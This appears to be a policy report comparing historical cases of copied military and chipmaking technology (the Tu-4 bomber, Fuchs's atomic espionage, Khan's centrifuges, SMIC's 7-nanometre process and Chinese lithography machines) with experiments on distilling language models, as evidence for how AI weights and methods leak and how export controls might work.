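Germany may also have started with more than they suggest. It was new to warships, but its Krupp steelworks made better armour plate than the British, and its chemical industry made excellent propellants. China in the 1990s had experience only with combat aircraft based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. If so, the comparison reflects what each country could already do as much as the complexity of what it was copying, and two cases aren't enough to separate those explanations.

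Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) responded to the article in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Gilli and Gilli had criticised Michael Horowitz, among other scholars, for treating military hardware as easy to copy. They told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that the most common objection to their argument was that a country with enough political will finds a way. Mauro Gilli answered that China had worked on this kind of engine since the 1980s and that its most advanced models still exploded in ground tests.

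Gady also objected that a rival may not need a copy. An anti-ship missile costs up to about a million dollars and can threaten an aircraft carrier that cost $13 billion. Gilli partly agreed, but noted that China was also buying carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently didn't consider missiles sufficient.

China has since made progress on engines. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* cites the new Chinese engines on the Y-20B military transport as a sign that the long effort is paying off. This suggests that the barrier is not permanent, though Gilli and Gilli claimed only that crossing it takes a great deal of time and money. The remaining gap may have more to do with how air forces use stealth. According to a US Air Force analysis covered in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China overrates the technology and underrates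 the way American forces combine stealth with everything else. The US Air Force is judging a rival, so its conclusion warrants some caution.

### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. This was close to an ideal small-quantity leak because a few documents described a weapon that had taken an enormous American laboratory three years to design. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same design on 29 August 1949.

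Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Instead, he proposed promising lines of research and dropped ideas into seminars, and the physicists then did the work independently, according to an account of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The physicist Rudolf Peierls explains in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books that Kurchatov decided to follow the American route. The leak thus helped him choose an approach, but his staff still had to make it work.

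Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved it roughly two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said that spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets six months to two years.

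None of these people could know how the project would have gone without Fuchs, and Flerov had his own reputation to protect. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the scientists were angry enough to publish the secret files. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it had left many questions for them to answer. In 1946, American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, which provides a rough outside check. The bomb came slightly earlier, which is consistent with the leaks saving a year or two, but an ordinary forecasting error could also explain the difference.

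The materials took longer to obtain than the design. A bomb of this type needs only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the first Soviet production reactor needed about 150 tonnes of uranium to make it, and the country had found very little on its own territory. In 1945 Soviet teams searched occupied Germany and came back with over 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later recalled Kurchatov saying that this find had saved about a year. If both recollections are roughly right, this one seizure saved about half as much time as all the spying.

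The Americans gave away perhaps the most important fact, that an atomic bomb would work, by using one. Soviet leaders had known about the Manhattan Project from their spies, but felt no urgency even as the United States prepared its first test. After Hiroshima, Stalin authorised a crash programme and told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for.

### Khan's centrifuges and Kemp's small teams

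Uranium bombs can be made without a reactor but require *enrichment*, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons usually use around 90%. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects nearer the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so an enrichment plant links many together.

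Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan needed those suppliers because it couldn't make many of the parts itself. Its agents bought thousands of hardened steel tubes from a Dutch firm, vacuum valves from Switzerland, and British equipment to control the speed of the motors. Pakistan could make weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, about a decade after the theft.

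The shopping list was so long because the drawings needed to leak only once, but the recipient then needed thousands of centrifuges, as a rough calculation shows. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing 90% enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 units, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Iran's first centrifuge model, based on a design that Khan supplied, manages roughly one unit a year. A plant would therefore need more than 5,000 of them to produce that amount in a year, or half as many to produce it in two.

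Libya shows how little a design can help an unprepared recipient. Khan's network sold Libya centrifuge parts and drawings for a bomb, and Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges, but it had few of the specialists or factories it needed. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from the network, and in December Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme without having enriched a useful amount of uranium.

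Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is much less optimistic about controls on parts and designs, arguing that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is now within the reach of developing countries. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and limited technical resources. He thinks lack of access to technology stopped being a serious constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary industrial skills improved while the machine stayed the same. Milan, in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, reproduces an estimate from Kemp's article that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million.

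This is a physical version of the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe for AI, but it doesn't apply equally to every way of enriching uranium. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the American enrichment company USEC gave up on laser enrichment in 1999, after the United States had spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on it.

Kemp concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting supply and more into the reasons that states want nuclear weapons. His view has some support, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though far more could presumably build centrifuges. But running thousands of centrifuges for years is much harder than acquiring a few working ones. Imperfect controls on parts can also be useful, because intelligence agencies may notice a country that has to buy parts abroad. Khan's customers were especially exposed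 to this, while a small team using its own workshops would be much harder to spot. Jenkins, who considers Kemp's article well researched, notes that American specialists have argued over supply and demand since 1945 and doubts that one study will settle the argument.

### Failed copies

Historians know about the Tu-4 because 850 of them flew, whereas a failed attempt to copy a foreign engine would probably leave only a file in a closed archive. Three successful Soviet copies could have come from three attempts or from thirty, and the success rate matters more for planning controls than the individual cases do. The known failures are also unusual, because failures are easier to find when a government advertised the project beforehand.

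Argentina provides one of the better-documented failures. Like the Soviet Union, it had Nene engines from Britain, and it had the German designer Kurt Tank to build a fighter around them. His Pulqui II flew but never entered production. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, which examines three failed national fighter programmes, links its end to the 1955 coup that overthrew Argentina's president, Juan Perón. The same engine helped the Soviet Union field a very successful fighter within three years, while Argentina built only prototypes. Industrial skill does not explain the whole difference, since the Argentine project also lost its patron.

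With AI methods, the missing cases may instead be mostly successes. A laboratory that failed to copy a rival's training method has little reason beyond embarrassment to hide the failure, but one that succeeded by using stolen information has a strong reason to keep quiet. A history of known AI leaks could therefore easily make copying look harder than it is.

These cases show what is possible better than they show what is likely. A handful of samples was enough to copy a complex bomber, but fifty terabytes of designs did not lead to an aircraft equal to the F-22. The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence because each depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the people best placed to guess often had a stake in the answer.

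### A control that counts kilograms

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed example of a control based on amounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons, works with a unit called the *significant quantity*. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb:

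| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, which is why the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Inspectors also consider how quickly a state could use the material. They aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for less enriched uranium, which would need further processing.

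The significant quantity, like the minimum useful quantity in AI, depends on the recipient's skill. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a good designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kilogram of plutonium. They wanted the IAEA to cut its figures to about an eighth, but the agency has not changed them.

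Even a well-chosen threshold depends on accurate measurement. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A 1% error in measuring that flow would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore use cameras, seals and close observation of the plant as well as the material accounts. Chips are easier to count because each one is a separate object and can carry a serial number.

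The November 2026 American rule on remote access to chips has a similar threshold, at about 760 H100s. But the IAEA's figures are based on a physical limit, since plutonium below a critical mass doesn't explode. A smaller stock of chips only makes a training run slower, so there is no natural threshold below which it is harmless, and a government has to decide how much delay is worth the restrictions needed to achieve it.

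The IAEA has also been able to use the same plutonium figures for decades because the amount in a bomb has changed slowly, but a fixed chip threshold soon becomes too generous as training methods improve. Chips are also much more widespread than plutonium. Companies sell them by the million for ordinary business, customers can rent them from another continent, and they emit no radiation that would reveal their location. States accept IAEA inspectors under signed agreements, whereas chip export controls target buyers who never agreed to them.

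Chips also differ from plutonium in that they can be reused. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, but the same cluster of chips can train one model after another, and each of those models can leak in a single copy.

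## Case studies of copied chips and chipmaking machines

Nvidia sells its chips by the million, so a foreign government would have little trouble getting one to study, but what it could do with the sample is less certain. A sample helps much more with copying the chip's design than with copying the machines that make it or producing the chip in volume.

### How engineers take a chip apart

A chip is a small, flat piece of silicon, called a *die*, with transistors on its surface and a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them. To study one, engineers have to open the package, the plastic or ceramic case that protects the die and connects it to a circuit board. They usually X-ray the package to find the die and its connections, then dissolve the plastic with hot nitric or sulphuric acid, which doesn't damage the silicon.

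They then polish or etch away the wiring one layer at a time, from the top down. Modern layers are so thin that a slight tilt would expose parts of two at once. After removing each layer, they photograph the one beneath with an electron microscope. Software joins the thousands of overlapping pictures into one map of the layer and aligns it with the maps of neighbouring layers. This process destroys the die, so a laboratory needs a few spares.

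The last step is to reconstruct the circuit. Software traces each wire along its layer and through the vertical connections to other layers, and identifies the small groups of transistors that designers reuse as building blocks. The result is a *netlist*, a list of all the components and the connections between them. Analysts then work out which parts of the circuit store data, do arithmetic or move data.

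This is a great deal of work for a large chip. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres. At five nanometres to a pixel, an image of one layer would contain about 33 trillion pixels, and a microscope that records 20 million pixels a second would need 19 days to take it. Analysts therefore often reconstruct only the parts they care about, but a well-funded state could buy more microscopes and reconstruct the whole chip.

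A teardown reveals a chip's layout and, with enough patience, its architecture. A cross-section of the die shows the dimensions and materials of each layer. Neither method reveals the factory's recipe, meaning the temperatures, gases, timings and machine settings for hundreds of steps. A working sample also doesn't reveal the *yield*, the share of dies that work, because the factory throws the bad ones away. Most of the software that customers need to program the chip is stored elsewhere, and the copyist still has to find suppliers of tools and chemicals.

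Even the layout isn't ready to use, because designers draw it to suit one factory's process. A factory with a coarser process has to redraw it and may have to split one chip into several.

### Soviet computers and microprocessors

In 1969 the Soviet Union joined with five East European countries to build Ryad, a family of computers that imitated IBM's System/360. The System/360 was a range of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, describes Ryad as effectively a reverse-engineered version of the IBM system.

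The Ryad computers were loose copies of IBM's. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), no Ryad model exactly matched any IBM model in arithmetic and storage. The designers adopted IBM's instruction set, the list of basic commands a computer can carry out, and built machines to obey it from their own components. Those components differed so much from IBM's that a detailed copy of the circuits would have been useless. The results varied with the engineers. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but an IBM program failed when Hungarian engineers tried it on a smaller Ryad model, the ES-1020.

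The CIA concluded that IBM's technical information, some of it public and some proprietary, had helped the designers more than obtaining and studying IBM hardware. Choosing the System/360 also reduced their risk considerably, because IBM had already proved that the design would sell and that factories could mass-produce it. But the designers sometimes went wrong by following Western engineering ideas that weren't yet ready for production.

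IBM first produced the System/360 in 1964–65, and the first Ryad computers went into production in 1972. The CIA put the Soviet lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow, leaving Soviet users in the late 1980s with machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. An undated CIA paper, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, judged the project to be at least three years behind schedule.

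Soviet chipmakers did rather better with microprocessors, chips that hold a computer's whole central unit. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) matched six American microprocessors with Soviet copies that appeared four to seven years later. Intel's 8086, for example, was the model for the Soviet K1810. Soviet engineers again adapted the designs to their own factories. They relied heavily on "bit-slice" chips, which each handle only a few bits and must be combined to form a processor. The CIA attributed this to weak manufacturing, because a single-chip processor is cheaper and more reliable but harder to make.

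Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary information, that Soviet production was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Low volume also lowers a factory's yield, the share of its chips that work. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to making chips in huge numbers, which quickly exposed the production steps that were ruining chips.

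The estimates of four to seven years therefore understate the American lead. They compare when customers first received equivalent products, and the CIA thought the lead would be at least several years longer if the comparison could account for volume and quality.

However, the difficulty of copying did not cause all of the lag. The CIA listed many other causes, including production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, managers who had no reason to take risks, and secrecy so strict that institutes duplicated each other's work. A better-run country might have caught up faster with the same samples, or needed fewer of them, since at least one Soviet microprocessor that an American firm examined in 1978 suggested that Soviet engineers could design their own chips.

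The lag may have mattered little to the Soviet armed forces. The CIA believed that the country had enough computers for its most important low-volume projects, but that other users would face shortages. A few thousand mediocre processors can guide many missiles but would contribute almost nothing to training a large AI model, so a copying programme that met military needs in the 1980s would be inadequate for AI.

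### The Bucy report

Some people in the American chip industry had already argued that the government was guarding the wrong things. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who led the task force that wrote it for the US Defense Department. Four subcommittees examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (mainly chips), and Gordon Moore of Intel served on the last one.

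All four concluded that the essence of a technology is the detailed knowledge of how to do things, and that companies seldom pass it on by accident. They ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchanges and training. Manufacturing equipment came sixth if the seller supplied know-how with it and eleventh if not. Finished products sold without maintenance and operating data came fourteenth, just above undocumented proposals, sales literature and trade exhibits.

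The arrangements rank higher the more effort the seller puts in. In the most effective ones, the buyer asks a question, tries out the answer and comes back with another question, often for several years. Selling a product involves no such exchange, and the Defense Science Board judged that reverse engineering was rarely an effective way to discover current design and manufacturing methods. It acknowledged that products and literature could help a country choose which approach to pursue, which is much the same benefit that Soviet designers got from IBM.

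The task force concluded from this that a government should judge a finished product by what the buyer can do with it, and need not worry much about what the buyer might learn from it. The tightest controls should go to know-how and to *keystone equipment*, the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. The task force also dismissed buyers' promises about end use, since nobody can stop a buyer from using a machine to make military components if it is capable of making them. It thought know-how deserved the most care because its release was irreversible. In the terms used here, the task force was treating the release of know-how as small-quantity leakage.

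It also argued that controls should depend on the type of advance. When two countries are improving the same technology step by step, the gap narrows whatever governments do, and controls can only delay this. After a sudden jump that few people understand, a government has a better chance of keeping the key elements secret for years.

The members based the ranking on their own judgement and admitted that it was arbitrary. Many of them were executives of companies that stood to sell more if the US government relaxed its controls on products. The judgement about reverse engineering concerns only *current* technology, so a Soviet copy that came six years late doesn't contradict it.

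The top of the ranking also has a counterexample. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a turnkey factory from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation. The firm handed over the factory in Yerevan in December 1976, with enough documentation to build more like it, and stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The factory could make 120 million bits a year. According to the CIA, it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The task force had specified that the recipient needs adequate supplies and infrastructure, but it had also said that the Soviet Union had them.

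Congress adopted part of the report in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, with the emphasis on know-how and keystone equipment. But the government kept its controls on products. A definition of technology published by the Congressional Research Service (1982) includes end products as well as know-how and keystone equipment. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) warned of a massive and well-organised effort to obtain Western technology, and officials who believed this were probably reluctant to remove anything from a list.

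Scientists and exporters complained about the controls. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* gives an estimate that controls on high-technology trade were costing the United States at least $9 billion a year, although the Soviet Union could make some of the controlled goods itself or buy them elsewhere. A consultant to the National Academy of Sciences panel said its members generally thought that many of the controls the Defense Department was attempting were impractical.

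Today's controls on AI chips pass the report's test even though they restrict a finished product. The United States limits sales of H100s because of what a buyer can do with a warehouse full of them.

### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has come closer than the Soviet Union did to matching a foreign manufacturing process. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for clients, announced that it had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. ("7-nanometre" names a generation of processes and no longer measures any part of the chip.) The first images suggested that SMIC had closely copied the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC had started volume production using it four years earlier.

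A teardown can show that two processes produce similar structures, but not why. SMIC may have studied TSMC's chips. It also hired Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC, as joint chief executive in 2017. A less suspicious explanation is that both companies bought machines from the same suppliers and SMIC wanted to attract customers who already had designs for TSMC's process. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the images don't show how much each contributed.

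SMIC had to reach the result with older *lithography* machines than the newest factories use. Lithography is the step that prints circuit patterns on a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many dies at once. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The better ones, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer details. SMIC uses immersion machines and exposes the most detailed layers two, three or four times, with a slightly different pattern each time. This technique, called *multi-patterning*, takes longer, and each additional exposure adds a risk of spoiling the wafer.

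*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, reports that SMIC's next process, at 5 nanometres, will cost an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Those figures come from a March 2025 news item, published before SMIC had finished developing the process, so they are projections at best. They also conflict if the 40–50% is the extra cost of a working chip. If TSMC's yield is 80% and SMIC's is 20%, SMIC needs four wafers to get as many working chips as TSMC gets from one. If each wafer also costs SMIC 45% more, each working chip costs 5.8 times as much. Either the 40–50% refers to something like the cost of a wafer, or the yield is much better than 20%.

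ASML shipped 129 immersion lithography machines in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 90 of them. The think tank estimates that those 90 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers, which looks too high. It says that a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. If a dozen of those need two to four exposures each, one wafer takes roughly 92 to 116 exposures. At its rated speed, each machine could make 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 machines running nonstop could finish about two million wafers a year. Using older machines for the less detailed layers could raise that total, but downtime and demand from memory-chip makers, who also use immersion machines, would lower it.

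The argument holds even if the yield is far lower. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that is SMIC's main customer for AI chips, has a target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only a fifth of them work, Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers. Yields this low make each chip expensive, but a government willing to pay can still get them.

Yet according to the American Enterprise Institute, China produces only 1–2% as much as the US-led chip industry. Lithography therefore can't be the only constraint, and the think tank names memory and the packaging of finished AI chips as two others. It also reports that most of the roughly 800,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC had made and China had stockpiled before American sanctions took effect. Huawei was thus still relying on foreign dies to supply AI chips in large numbers three years after SMIC's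 process had appeared in a Bitcoin miner.

The American Enterprise Institute wants much stricter controls on lithography machines, so it has a reason to emphasise how much existing machines can do. Its main recommendation, which is close to the Bucy report's, is that governments regulate a machine by its technical abilities, such as how precisely it aligns a chip's layers. A buyer's declaration that it will make only older chips gives little assurance once the machine is in the factory.

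### Chinese lithography machines

China would need fewer foreign machines if it could make its own. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, began producing immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to a story in The Straits Times (2026), *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with about 130 a year from ASML. Even 20 would be less than a quarter of the number Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024.

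The story's anonymous source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan also doubted that a handful of machines mattered much. A prototype can print a good pattern and still be unable to do what a factory needs, which is to process thousands of wafers quickly, with each layer in the right place and few breakdowns.

The leading Chinese design also contains parts that China can't yet make. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the design uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both statements are true, the lenses must have reached China indirectly, perhaps inside older machines. Huawei is paying for much of the work and persuading chipmakers to try the results. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm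 Bernstein, told the newspaper that a prototype achieves nothing by itself, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to coordinate.

An EUV machine is even harder to copy. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the vapour gives off light that almost every material absorbs. Lenses would absorb the light, so the machine guides it to the wafer with mirrors, and Zeiss takes months to make each set. Each machine contains over 100,000 parts. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019.

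Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

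The evidence comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, though Reuters confirmed some points with others. If the 2030 date holds, China will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, compared with ASML's eighteen. The shorter time would be unsurprising, because ASML had to find out whether such a machine could work at all. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and that only the timing was in doubt.

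By late 2026 there was no report that the machine had produced a chip. In August, James described it as a prototype that had made none. In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, also showed a prototype EUV light source that month and claimed that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the prototype produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use 250 watts or more. Since a brighter source exposes a wafer faster, a machine using the prototype would be roughly seventeen times slower, even if everything else in it were perfect.

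Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thought China's announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their money. Ahn also recalled an earlier Chinese lithography machine that attracted attention but, as far as he knew, never reached mass production.

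That leaves estimates from about 2030 to after 2036. The people who favour the early date have seen the Shenzhen project but presumably have a stake in it. The Korean professors have no such stake, but they were commenting on a different prototype and may know little about the secret one. A minimum of ten years seems too confident, given that outsiders failed to foresee the Shenzhen machine. But the 2028 target is for making chips on a prototype, not for making them in volume, and ASML's history suggests that getting from one to the other takes years.

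### Whether samples or people carried the knowledge

At the Shenzhen laboratory, a team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart components from EUV and DUV machines and puts them back together, while a camera above each desk records the work. Anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. People involved told Reuters that this reverse engineering from samples was a key part of the effort.

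They also said that the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China had offered foreign-based chip specialists signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. It especially sought recently retired engineers, who still knew the technology but had fewer obligations to an employer. Recruits worked under false names, and one engineer recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using false names.

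The prototype's uneven progress fits the view that people mattered more. The recruits included Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Shenzhen prototype produces EUV light, but its main weakness is the optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss, and Reuters mentions no recruits from Zeiss. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mirrors may be the hardest part for anyone to make, and a Chinese institute has at least directed the light through its own optical system.

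The Shenzhen team used samples for parts as well as knowledge. It salvaged components from old ASML machines and built them into the prototype. It also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to two of the agency's sources. One set of used parts is enough for a prototype, but a production line needs a set for every machine, and second-hand dealers can't supply those indefinitely. The same limit applies to the German lenses in the DUV machine. A project that began with small-quantity leakage therefore needs bulk access to make machines in quantity, and export officials are much more likely to notice that.

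Controls on people have been weak so far. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters. European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees. The company can restrict what each employee sees, and it says that only selected employees have access to information about EUV. Under such limits, each recruit brings knowledge of only one part of the machine, so China has to hire many people to piece together the rest. It seems to have done so, at least for some parts.

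The hardware cases therefore fit both threat models. A chip's design can leak through a few samples. A lithography machine's design can leak through a few dozen people and some old parts, if the recipient has thousands of engineers to work on it. Making either in volume takes equipment and supplies that a government can count. The design knowledge in a smuggled H100 is probably the wrong thing to worry about, because China struggles to manufacture such chips, and the H100 reveals little about how to do that.

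The seller of a chipmaking machine keeps some power over the buyer after the sale. ASML's immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, which the company often carries out in China, and the American Enterprise Institute wants governments to stop this servicing. A stolen file of weights needs no service from its maker, so its maker has no comparable power. A ban on maintenance could reduce Chinese output fairly quickly, unless Chinese engineers have learned to do the work themselves. It would also give SMIC a strong reason to put up with Aishengna's machines while they are still bad. With demanding customers and a growing number of machines in use, Aishengna would find its mistakes much sooner.

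## Experiments on how much model output a student model needs

Researchers can copy part of a language model's ability in an afternoon. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from a Google model, chose 1,000 of them and trained a student model on those in 26 minutes, using 16 H100s. Because distillation on this scale takes so little compute, researchers can vary the amount of teacher output and measure what the student gains. The training sets in these experiments range from under a thousand examples to more than a million. How many examples a student needs depends mostly on what it could already do and how closely it must match the teacher.

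### What the teacher provides

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A distiller who can see those probabilities can train the student to match them. At each position in a text, the training minimises

−Σₐ P_T(a) log P_S(a),

where P_T(a) and P_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *a*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

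A distiller who sees only the finished answer trains the student to make that answer as probable as possible. For a prompt *q* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, give the quantity to minimise as

−Σₜ log P_S(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over all the tokens in the answer.

If the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, a student trained on those probabilities gets both numbers at once. Sampled text includes only one of the tokens, so a student trained on text would need many similar answers to learn the 60–40 split. Text is therefore a noisier training signal, and the distiller needs more of it.

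An API normally permits only the second method. Token probabilities were once widely available too, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted them because they make a model easier to extract. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use either method on it.

In both cases the student studies text that it didn't write. In *on-policy distillation*, the student attempts the problem itself and the teacher scores each token of the attempt. A common version minimises

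Σₜ [log P_S(yₜ) − log P_T(yₜ)],

averaged over the student's own answers, which penalises tokens that the student considers likely and the teacher considers unlikely. The student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, and a good teacher's own answers rarely contain those mistakes. But the distiller needs the teacher's probabilities for somebody else's text, which closed APIs seldom supply. It could ask the teacher for a written grade instead, though a grade contains much less information. It also has to keep sending new attempts, because they change as the student improves.

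In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models to guide a student's reinforcement learning, since this would cost too much and add little. In his view, distillation matters mainly in *fine-tuning*, when developers train an existing model further on chosen examples. The experiments below all use fine-tuning on text.

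### From 817 examples to 1.2 million

Most of these experiments use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The 2024 test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The student models mostly come from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and have 32 billion or 7 billion weights (32B or 7B).

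In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B student on 817 examples. They started with tens of millions of problems, kept those that strong models often failed, and looked for solutions that explained and checked each step. Some solutions came from people and others from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, so this was only partly distillation. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%.

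Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. When they forced it to think longer before answering, it reached 56.7%, compared with Gemini's 60%.

The two groups report starting scores for the same model that differ by ten points, or three problems on this test. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one. A gap of this size could easily be noise.

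Careful selection doesn't seem to be essential if the problems are hard enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training a student on 920 old AIME problems and R1's answers to them, with no filtering. The student beat three models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

The largest training sets come from DeepSeek and the OpenThoughts project, a group of mostly academic researchers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it released alongside R1. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to choose examples, then trained a 7B student on 1.2 million answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model in the Qwen family. The table compares the students' scores on AIME 2024.

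| Training examples | 32B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% or 26.7% | 15.0% |
| 817 (LIMO) | 57.1% | – |
| 1,000 (s1) | 50.0% | – |
| 17,000 (Bespoke-Stratos, from R1) | 63.3% | 14.3% |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts, from R1) | 50.2% | 29.3% |
| About 800,000 (DeepSeek, from R1) | 72.6% | 51.3% |
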